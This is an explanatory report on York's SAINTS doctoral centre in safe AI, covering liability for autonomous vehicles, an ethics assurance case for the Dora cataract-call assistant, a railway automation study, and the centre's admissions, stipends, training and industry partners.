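Burton and colleagues argue that tort law should be "tech neutral", so that it favours a new technology only when it is safer. They propose a statute under which courts would treat an autonomous system as a person solely to make its user liable. A delivery firm would then be liable for its robots' accidents as it is for its couriers'. The proposal avoids giving machines legal rights, but courts would have to decide what counts as negligence by a machine. For example, a robot might mistake a child for a litter bin, which no courier would do, yet avoid many accidents that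 tired couriers cause.

### Who answers for a self-driving car?

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, insurers compensate people injured by self-driving vehicles. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that this remains the route for civil claims by other road users, alongside new "redress notices" that ministers can issue to the companies responsible. In *Liability to Licensing*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons also expects the 2018 Act to remain the basis of civil liability.

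The 2024 Act deals mainly with authorisation and criminal responsibility. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for making sure that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. This is close to a legal duty of lifelong assurance. Ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle no longer meets the standard.

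Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself, and commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car's earlier behaviour leads to an offence moments after that person takes over, they are still immune unless their own driving falls below that of a careful and competent driver.

The immunity normally ends when the transition period does, whether or not the driver has taken control. If the driver is asleep and the car then drifts into another lane, the driver could be prosecuted. The exception is an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with the unanswered demand. Once the driver produces enough evidence to raise that issue, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The driver must first prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so the car's records are likely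 to be very important.

These rules protect drivers better than Herzberg's case might suggest, but they are not yet in practical use. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. That statement was still a draft in September 2026, as ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* shows.

### An ethics case for a telephone assistant

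A system can satisfy the law and still treat some people unfairly. York's philosophers and engineers have therefore adapted the safety case into an ethics assurance case, which is the basis of the top level of the BIG argument. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to apply an ethics assurance case to a real system, Ufonia's Dora. Dora telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it.

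Kaas and colleagues' main claim is that using Dora for its intended purpose and in its intended setting is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably object. They support this with claims about benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy, and then ask whether patients, clinicians, hospitals and the developer share these fairly. They must also be transparent, which means producing evidence and stating their assumptions.

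The evidence on routine performance is fairly good. Dora had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86% when measured against an ophthalmologist's judgement, so it identified most patients who needed attention and cleared most who didn't. In a review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment, which is 60% of those who completed the call and 44% of all the patients called. In another study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 for willingness to recommend it.

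Kaas and colleagues found that individual clinicians have little chance to refuse Dora, because hospitals decide whether to adopt it. Clinicians can intervene before the calls start, but they can do much less once Dora has the list of patients, and it can call 80 of them at once. Letting a clinician intervene in every call would remove much of the benefit. Clinicians might also be left with only the difficult cases, which could increase burnout. The researchers recommended that hospitals clarify who is responsible when something goes wrong. They also suggested that patients should be able to choose a human caller, which would particularly help people with complex needs.

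The case doesn't yet establish its main claim. The findings came from four workshops among the authors, three of whom worked for Ufonia. Ufonia's staff had also helped to produce the studies of the 1,015 calls and of patients' opinions. Kaas and colleagues planned to bring in patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later. Their absence matters more than in an ordinary safety case, because the claim is about what they could reasonably reject.

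They found no clear case of a group that bore risks without adequate benefit or lost too much autonomy. However, they assumed that the limits on clinicians' autonomy were not "undue", which they admitted was an open question. They also had no common scale for comparing, say, a patient's convenience with a doctor's loss of control. The exercise was better at finding neglected problems than at showing that Dora was acceptable.

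### A doctoral researcher's work on railways

York's established staff did most of the work described so far. Poppy Fynes, a doctoral researcher at SAINTS, is the fourth of five authors on *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated trains. The first author, Josh Hunter, belongs to the CfAA. Siemens Mobility supported the work, and the train drivers' union ASLEF cooperated, though the paper does not describe how.

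Hunter and colleagues asked how a system could use the knowledge of context that drivers rely on. A driver approaching a station attends to different things from one cruising between stations. Existing collections of railway images rarely record such context and have other weaknesses. UK drivers should be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before they pass it, which at 125 miles an hour is 220 to 440 metres away. The team tested an image detector based on one of these collections on green signals at 400 metres, and it produced no valid detections.

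Their alternative divides a route into states, such as cruising or braking, separated by "milestones" such as a signal or the edge of a platform. In a train simulator, they made 25 runs from Swalwell Junction to Newcastle and collected more than two million data points. They then compared two ways of predicting the next power and brake settings.

The first, naive Bayes, multiplies together the probabilities of each observation, such as speed or signal limit, and gives them all equal weight. In the second, the team raised each probability to a power that depended on the train's state:

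score of a setting = P(setting) × product of P(observation | setting)^weight

A railway professional who knew the route helped set the weights. While the train was cruising, speed had a weight of 1.5 and acceleration only 0.1. An observation that is twice as likely under braking as under power favours braking by about 2.8 to 1 with a weight of 1.5, but by only 1.07 to 1 with a weight of 0.1.

| State | Naive Bayes | With weights | With weights and previous settings |
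|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 65–75% | about 80% | about 90% |
| Engine check | about 65% | about 60% | about 85% |
| Reducing speed | about 85% | 95–99% | about 82–99% |
| Acknowledging a signal warning | about 99% | about 99% | about 99% |

Context clearly helped in some states, but the experiment covered only one route. The team tuned the weights for the best results and did not report a test on a separate route. Accuracy here means predicting the control settings correctly, not driving safely. The simulator also gave the model the train's exact position and a perfect memory of earlier settings. Hunter and colleagues have struggled to reproduce that memory outside the simulator, and it is still unclear how a real train would reliably recognise a milestone.

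The paper relates indirectly to human control. It uses an expert's knowledge to shape an automated system, but it doesn't test whether a driver could supervise that system or take over from it. Milestones might help with that, since a train could use a known point on the route to warn its driver well before a handover.

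## How doctoral researchers are chosen, trained and placed with partners

Prenika Anand joined the first SAINTS cohort in September 2024. She had a master's degree in applied digital health from Oxford, where she studied whether digital technology helps prevent social isolation among older people, and she wanted to work on AI and ageism. Her account of applying, in the University of York's *Applying for SAINTS CDT* (2024), is a useful guide to the early stages, although York published it to encourage more applications.

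### Selection

Applicants to SAINTS don't need to find a supervisor or write a research proposal first, as applicants for British PhDs often do. The University of York asks for their qualifications, work experience and skills in AI and teamwork, along with an "expression of interest" that connects their ideas to one of the two research themes. Habli's 2026 article, *Why safe AI needs diversity*, explains that the centre removes names, pronouns and previous institutions before staff assess the applications, so the panel learns who the candidates are only at interview.

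Those who pass this stage spend a day in York, where staff assess how they collaborate in round-table discussions and a panel interviews them. Assessing collaboration suits a programme that begins with a lot of teamwork, though one day of discussion among strangers may favour confident talkers.

Anand, an early applicant, went through a longer process with three stages: a screening, then an expression of interest and a research proposal, and finally the interview and group assessment. She liked that she could concentrate on her research questions before collecting references and academic records.

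Candidates normally need a first-class degree, or an upper second and a master's, but York also considers relevant work experience. They don't need a computing degree. Anyone who can't program attends a short course just before the PhD starts. An early version of York's answers to applicants describes the course as free and a week long. It is meant to let doctoral researchers "accurately examine statements and assumptions". For example, a lawyer should be able to check an engineer's claims about a model, even if they never build one.

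York does not accept people who want to keep a full-time job and study part-time, because UKRI won't pay them a stipend. This probably excludes some of the engineers and regulators who know most about how safety cases work in practice.

### Who gets the places

Women received five of the 11 offers SAINTS made for its first cohort and eight of the 13 for its second, or 54% overall. Habli compares this with the 29% of new postgraduate computer science students in 2024/25 who identified as female. The comparison somewhat favours SAINTS, because the centre also recruits from fields such as sociology and health sciences, which attract more women. Habli says that the balance holds across technical and non-technical disciplines but doesn't give separate figures. His figures are also for offers, and some candidates may have declined theirs.

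Habli reports that an analysis of doctoral applications at York found that candidates from ethnic minorities were significantly less likely to receive offers than White British candidates. SAINTS responded by making the first stage of selection anonymous and holding webinars for applicants. It also reserves at least one place a year for a Black British candidate who meets its academic threshold. He doesn't say how many such candidates have taken up a place.

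He argues that this matters for research as well as for fairness. Engineers who call a system "acceptably safe" have to decide to whom it is acceptable, and he thinks a more varied group will ask better questions about this. That is plausible, but a dozen doctoral researchers a year can't represent everyone a system affects. When York researchers assessed Dora, the telephone assistant for cataract patients, involving a few patients in the assessment would have helped more than having a more varied team.

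### Stipends and international places

SAINTS pays tuition fees and a tax-free stipend, and offers money for conferences. Until 2026 everyone received the same stipend, which followed UKRI's national minimum.

| Academic year | Home fee status | International fee status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | £19,237 | £19,237 |
| 2025–26 | £20,780 | £20,780 |
| 2026–27, new entrants | £31,000 | £21,805 |

The stipend rose by 8% in 2025, which UKRI described as the largest real-terms rise since 2003. TechExpert, a government pilot, offers a larger increase of up to £10,000 a year to 500 domestic doctoral students. The government's page on the scheme lists SAINTS among the participating centres.

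The University of York's advertisement for 2026 entry, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, offered a stipend of £31,000 a year to home students and £21,000 to international students. UKRI then set the new minimum at £21,805, according to Nairametrics' *UK to raise minimum PhD stipend to £21,805 from October* (2026). If York pays international students the minimum, those who started in 2026 receive at least £9,195 a year less than home students in the same cohort.

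According to the University of Oxford's *Government's national skills drive increases tech-focused doctoral stipends*, home students take part in additional TechExpert activities in return for the higher stipend, and the scheme is for new students. Home students who joined SAINTS in 2024 or 2025 therefore presumably still receive the ordinary rate.

York could not simply have extended the higher rate to everyone. The University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025), written for applicants to another centre in the scheme, explains that UKRI and the government set the eligibility rules to build national capability. The Edinburgh centre had no money of its own to make up the difference. TechExpert is a pilot, so applicants for 2027 entry can't count on getting £31,000.

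International applicants also compete for fewer places. York says that UKRI's funding arrangements limit the number each year, but it doesn't publish a figure. The limit at CENTA, another UKRI-funded programme, suggests the likely scale. According to its *Studentship FAQs*, CENTA may award up to 30% of each cohort's studentships to international students, which would mean three in a cohort of 12. CENTA also says that UKRI's money covers fees only at the home rate, so someone else has to pay the difference between home and international fees, which can reach £20,000 or more.

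Some rounds have been closed to international students. York's May 2025 advertisement specifically for lawyers, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), was open only to applicants with home fee status. Anand, an international student, could not have applied in that round. She recalls worrying whether she would find full funding for a PhD at all.

### Six months of shared courses

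For the first six months, doctoral researchers spend much of their time on taught courses and teamwork, with group and individual assessments. The courses cover the technical, legal, ethical and social sides of AI safety. Some teaching continues afterwards, as researchers gradually shift to team research and their individual projects. The courses do not lead to a separate master's degree.

Colin Paterson, who designed the programme of study, told the University of York that the shared modules should allow people from different disciplines to "speak the same language". Engineers and lawyers often mean different things by a word such as "responsible". If they discover this early in their training, they are less likely to misunderstand each other when they later write a paper together.

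Anand found the first month engaging and "tailored for absolute beginners" in each discipline, so someone with a law degree presumably learns little from the introduction to law.

The University of York's optional reading for applicants shows the range of subjects. York researchers wrote or co-wrote six of the 12 papers on the main list, including AMLAS, *Mind the Gaps* and the study of Dora. The first entry, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", sets out five ways a machine-learning system might cause accidents. One is distributional shift, which is also a central problem in lifelong assurance, so the two traditions overlap.

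Other papers on the list are about whether the law should treat an AI system as a person, and how AI affects inequality. A later version, for applicants in 2025, adds more law and policy, including the Law Commission's report on automated vehicles and a chapter by Phillip Morgan on tort. Even that version has no research paper from after 2023. It introduces York's way of thinking well, but is a poor guide to recent work on frontier AI.

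### Who leads what

Habli's colleagues divide the programme by subject and task. York published most of their profiles in 2024 and 2025, so some roles may have changed.

| Role | Person | Most recent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Ibrahim Habli | 2026 |
| Law | Phillip Morgan | 2026 |
| Equality, diversity and inclusion | Cynthia Iglesias | 2026 |
| AI | Richard Wilson | September 2025 |
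| Research | Jo Iacovides | April 2025 |
| Operations and partnerships | Ana MacIntosh | October 2024 |
| Training (co-lead) | Colin Paterson | September 2024 |
| Health economics and health sciences | Cynthia Iglesias | 2024 |
| Responsible AI | Jennifer Chubb | June 2024 |

Wilson oversees the two AI courses, comments on the choice of projects and recommends supervisors, according to the University of York's *Meet Professor Richard Wilson* (2025). Morgan coordinates the law supervisors and is also a part-time judge. Iacovides, who studies how people interact with computers, is on the core management team, according to the University of York's *Meet Dr Jo Iacovides* (2025).

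York does not appear to have named an ethics lead. Zoe Porter and Thomas Stoneham, both philosophers, were on the team that bid for the centre. In 2025 the university profiled Laura Fearnley, who trained in moral philosophy and works on the ethics and safety of AI.

Chubb, a sociologist with a background in philosophy, coordinates the training in responsible AI. She told the University of York that the training is meant to ensure that research on AI safety is conducted responsibly, serves the public interest and responds to the people it affects. Doctoral researchers write an action plan for their project and later write reflections on their time with partner organisations.

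York does not seem to have published the forms for either. Going by Chubb's description, a researcher studying breast-screening software might use the plan to say which patients the research could affect and how to involve them. After a few months with the company developing the software, they might consider whether its priorities had changed the research question. These exercises could be valuable, but researchers could also complete them as a formality, as can happen with safety cases.

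### From an interest to a thesis

Doctoral researchers agree on their projects with their supervisors after accepting a place. York says the choice depends on their skills and interests, the team they join, and the available data and case studies. Researchers therefore have less freedom than a philosopher working alone would, but they don't have to defend a plan they wrote before taking any courses.

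Projects can develop over time. Anand, for example, applied with an interest in AI and ageism, and by 2026 Habli was describing her subject as freedom from psychological harm in the context of human health. Her supervisors are an AI academic, a professor of mental health and a health scientist, and a single department would be unlikely to provide all three.

Kim Littler, another doctoral researcher, wanted her work to draw on industry, so the centre added a supervisor from Jaguar Land Rover to her supervision team. York had planned from the beginning for industry experts to join these teams and help turn practical experience into collaborations, according to the bid summary that UKRI published.

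Each doctoral researcher can spend part of the PhD working with a partner organisation on a research exchange. The degree ends with an 80,000-word thesis. Courses take up most of the first six months, leaving a full-time researcher about three and a half years for everything else, including the exchange.

A member of the academic team acts as careers lead and helps researchers with a professional development plan. York expects graduates to go into industry, regulation and the public sector as well as universities.

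### What the partners provide

York advertised "over thirty" partners in May and November 2025. A 2026 biography of Habli from another doctoral centre, the AI-Medical CDT, gives "over 36". The network may have grown, or York may have been rounding down. Neither figure shows how many partners have hosted a doctoral researcher.

Companies offer the most varied help. They can supply real data and case studies, give guest lectures, open their facilities and host research exchanges. Some also expect to hire graduates. A few do more. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, has provided a supervisor, and DNV has promised to support two studentships.

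Many of the regulators and policy organisations have offered to host exchanges. These exchanges may be especially useful, because a doctoral researcher at a regulator can see how officials judge safety cases written by others. Government bodies also belong to the network, though York describes their contribution only in general terms.

Among the charities, Lloyd's Register Foundation offers contacts and secondments.

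In return, partners hear about new research and get help with recruitment. MacIntosh, who manages the relationships with partners, lists both alongside placements and sponsorship in the University of York's *Meet Dr Ana MacIntosh* (2024).

### NATS and Paige

NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, in a typical year handles about 2.5 million flights through UK airspace and the North Atlantic. It already uses machine learning and optimisation tools, and it is investigating whether AI could predict conflicts between aircraft, automate routine tasks and help controllers make decisions.

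Sarah Dow, who manages research and development capability at NATS, explained its interest in SAINTS in an interview with the University of York in autumn 2024. NATS needs approval for its systems and must keep assessing them once they are in use, so it has a practical need for lifelong assurance. It also wants AI to work alongside controllers. Like the radiologist using the screening program, controllers may stop looking for problems themselves, and engineers can't assess that danger by testing the software alone.

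Dow gave two further reasons. Future air traffic systems will probably run on cloud and distributed computing, and NATS will have to show that this computing is secure. NATS also thinks responsible use of AI requires the full involvement of its staff, especially controllers, and it had recently set up an AI policy group.

NATS had worked with York before SAINTS existed. Dow said that the two had spent five years working together on increased automation in safety-critical systems. One project, WIZARD, produced a prototype of a human-AI team. In January 2024, York's programme with Lloyd's Register Foundation announced another project, on how to assure automated decision-making tools for air traffic control. York's established staff run these projects, but doctoral researchers can draw on them for research problems and contacts.

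Dow managed a long collaborative European project on the spacing between aircraft at airports, from the first concept until NATS accepted it as an investment. The tool it produced went into service at Heathrow in 2018 and later at other airports. She advised doctoral researchers to stay in regular touch with industry so that their work remains relevant and leads to collaborations and jobs. She did not say how many doctoral researchers NATS would host, or whether it would sponsor any.

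Paige, which develops AI software for examining tissue samples, has a weaker public link to SAINTS. In November 2023 it announced that it had written a letter supporting York's bid. Its field suits the centre well because hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, so software that works in one laboratory may do worse in another. The letter shows that Paige liked the proposal, but not that it has since shared data or taken on a doctoral researcher.

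### Independence from partners

A partner may help to supervise a project, supply its data and later offer the researcher a job. This is awkward if the findings are bad for the partner. For example, if a doctoral researcher on exchange found that a company's product was less safe than the company claimed in its safety case, the company could object to publication or withdraw the data, and the researcher might hesitate to annoy a likely employer.

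UKRI's funding helps protect the independence of the research, because a partner company can't cut off a stipend it doesn't pay. That protection is weaker where a partner supports the studentship. No public source explains what else protects research that partners sponsor and help to shape.
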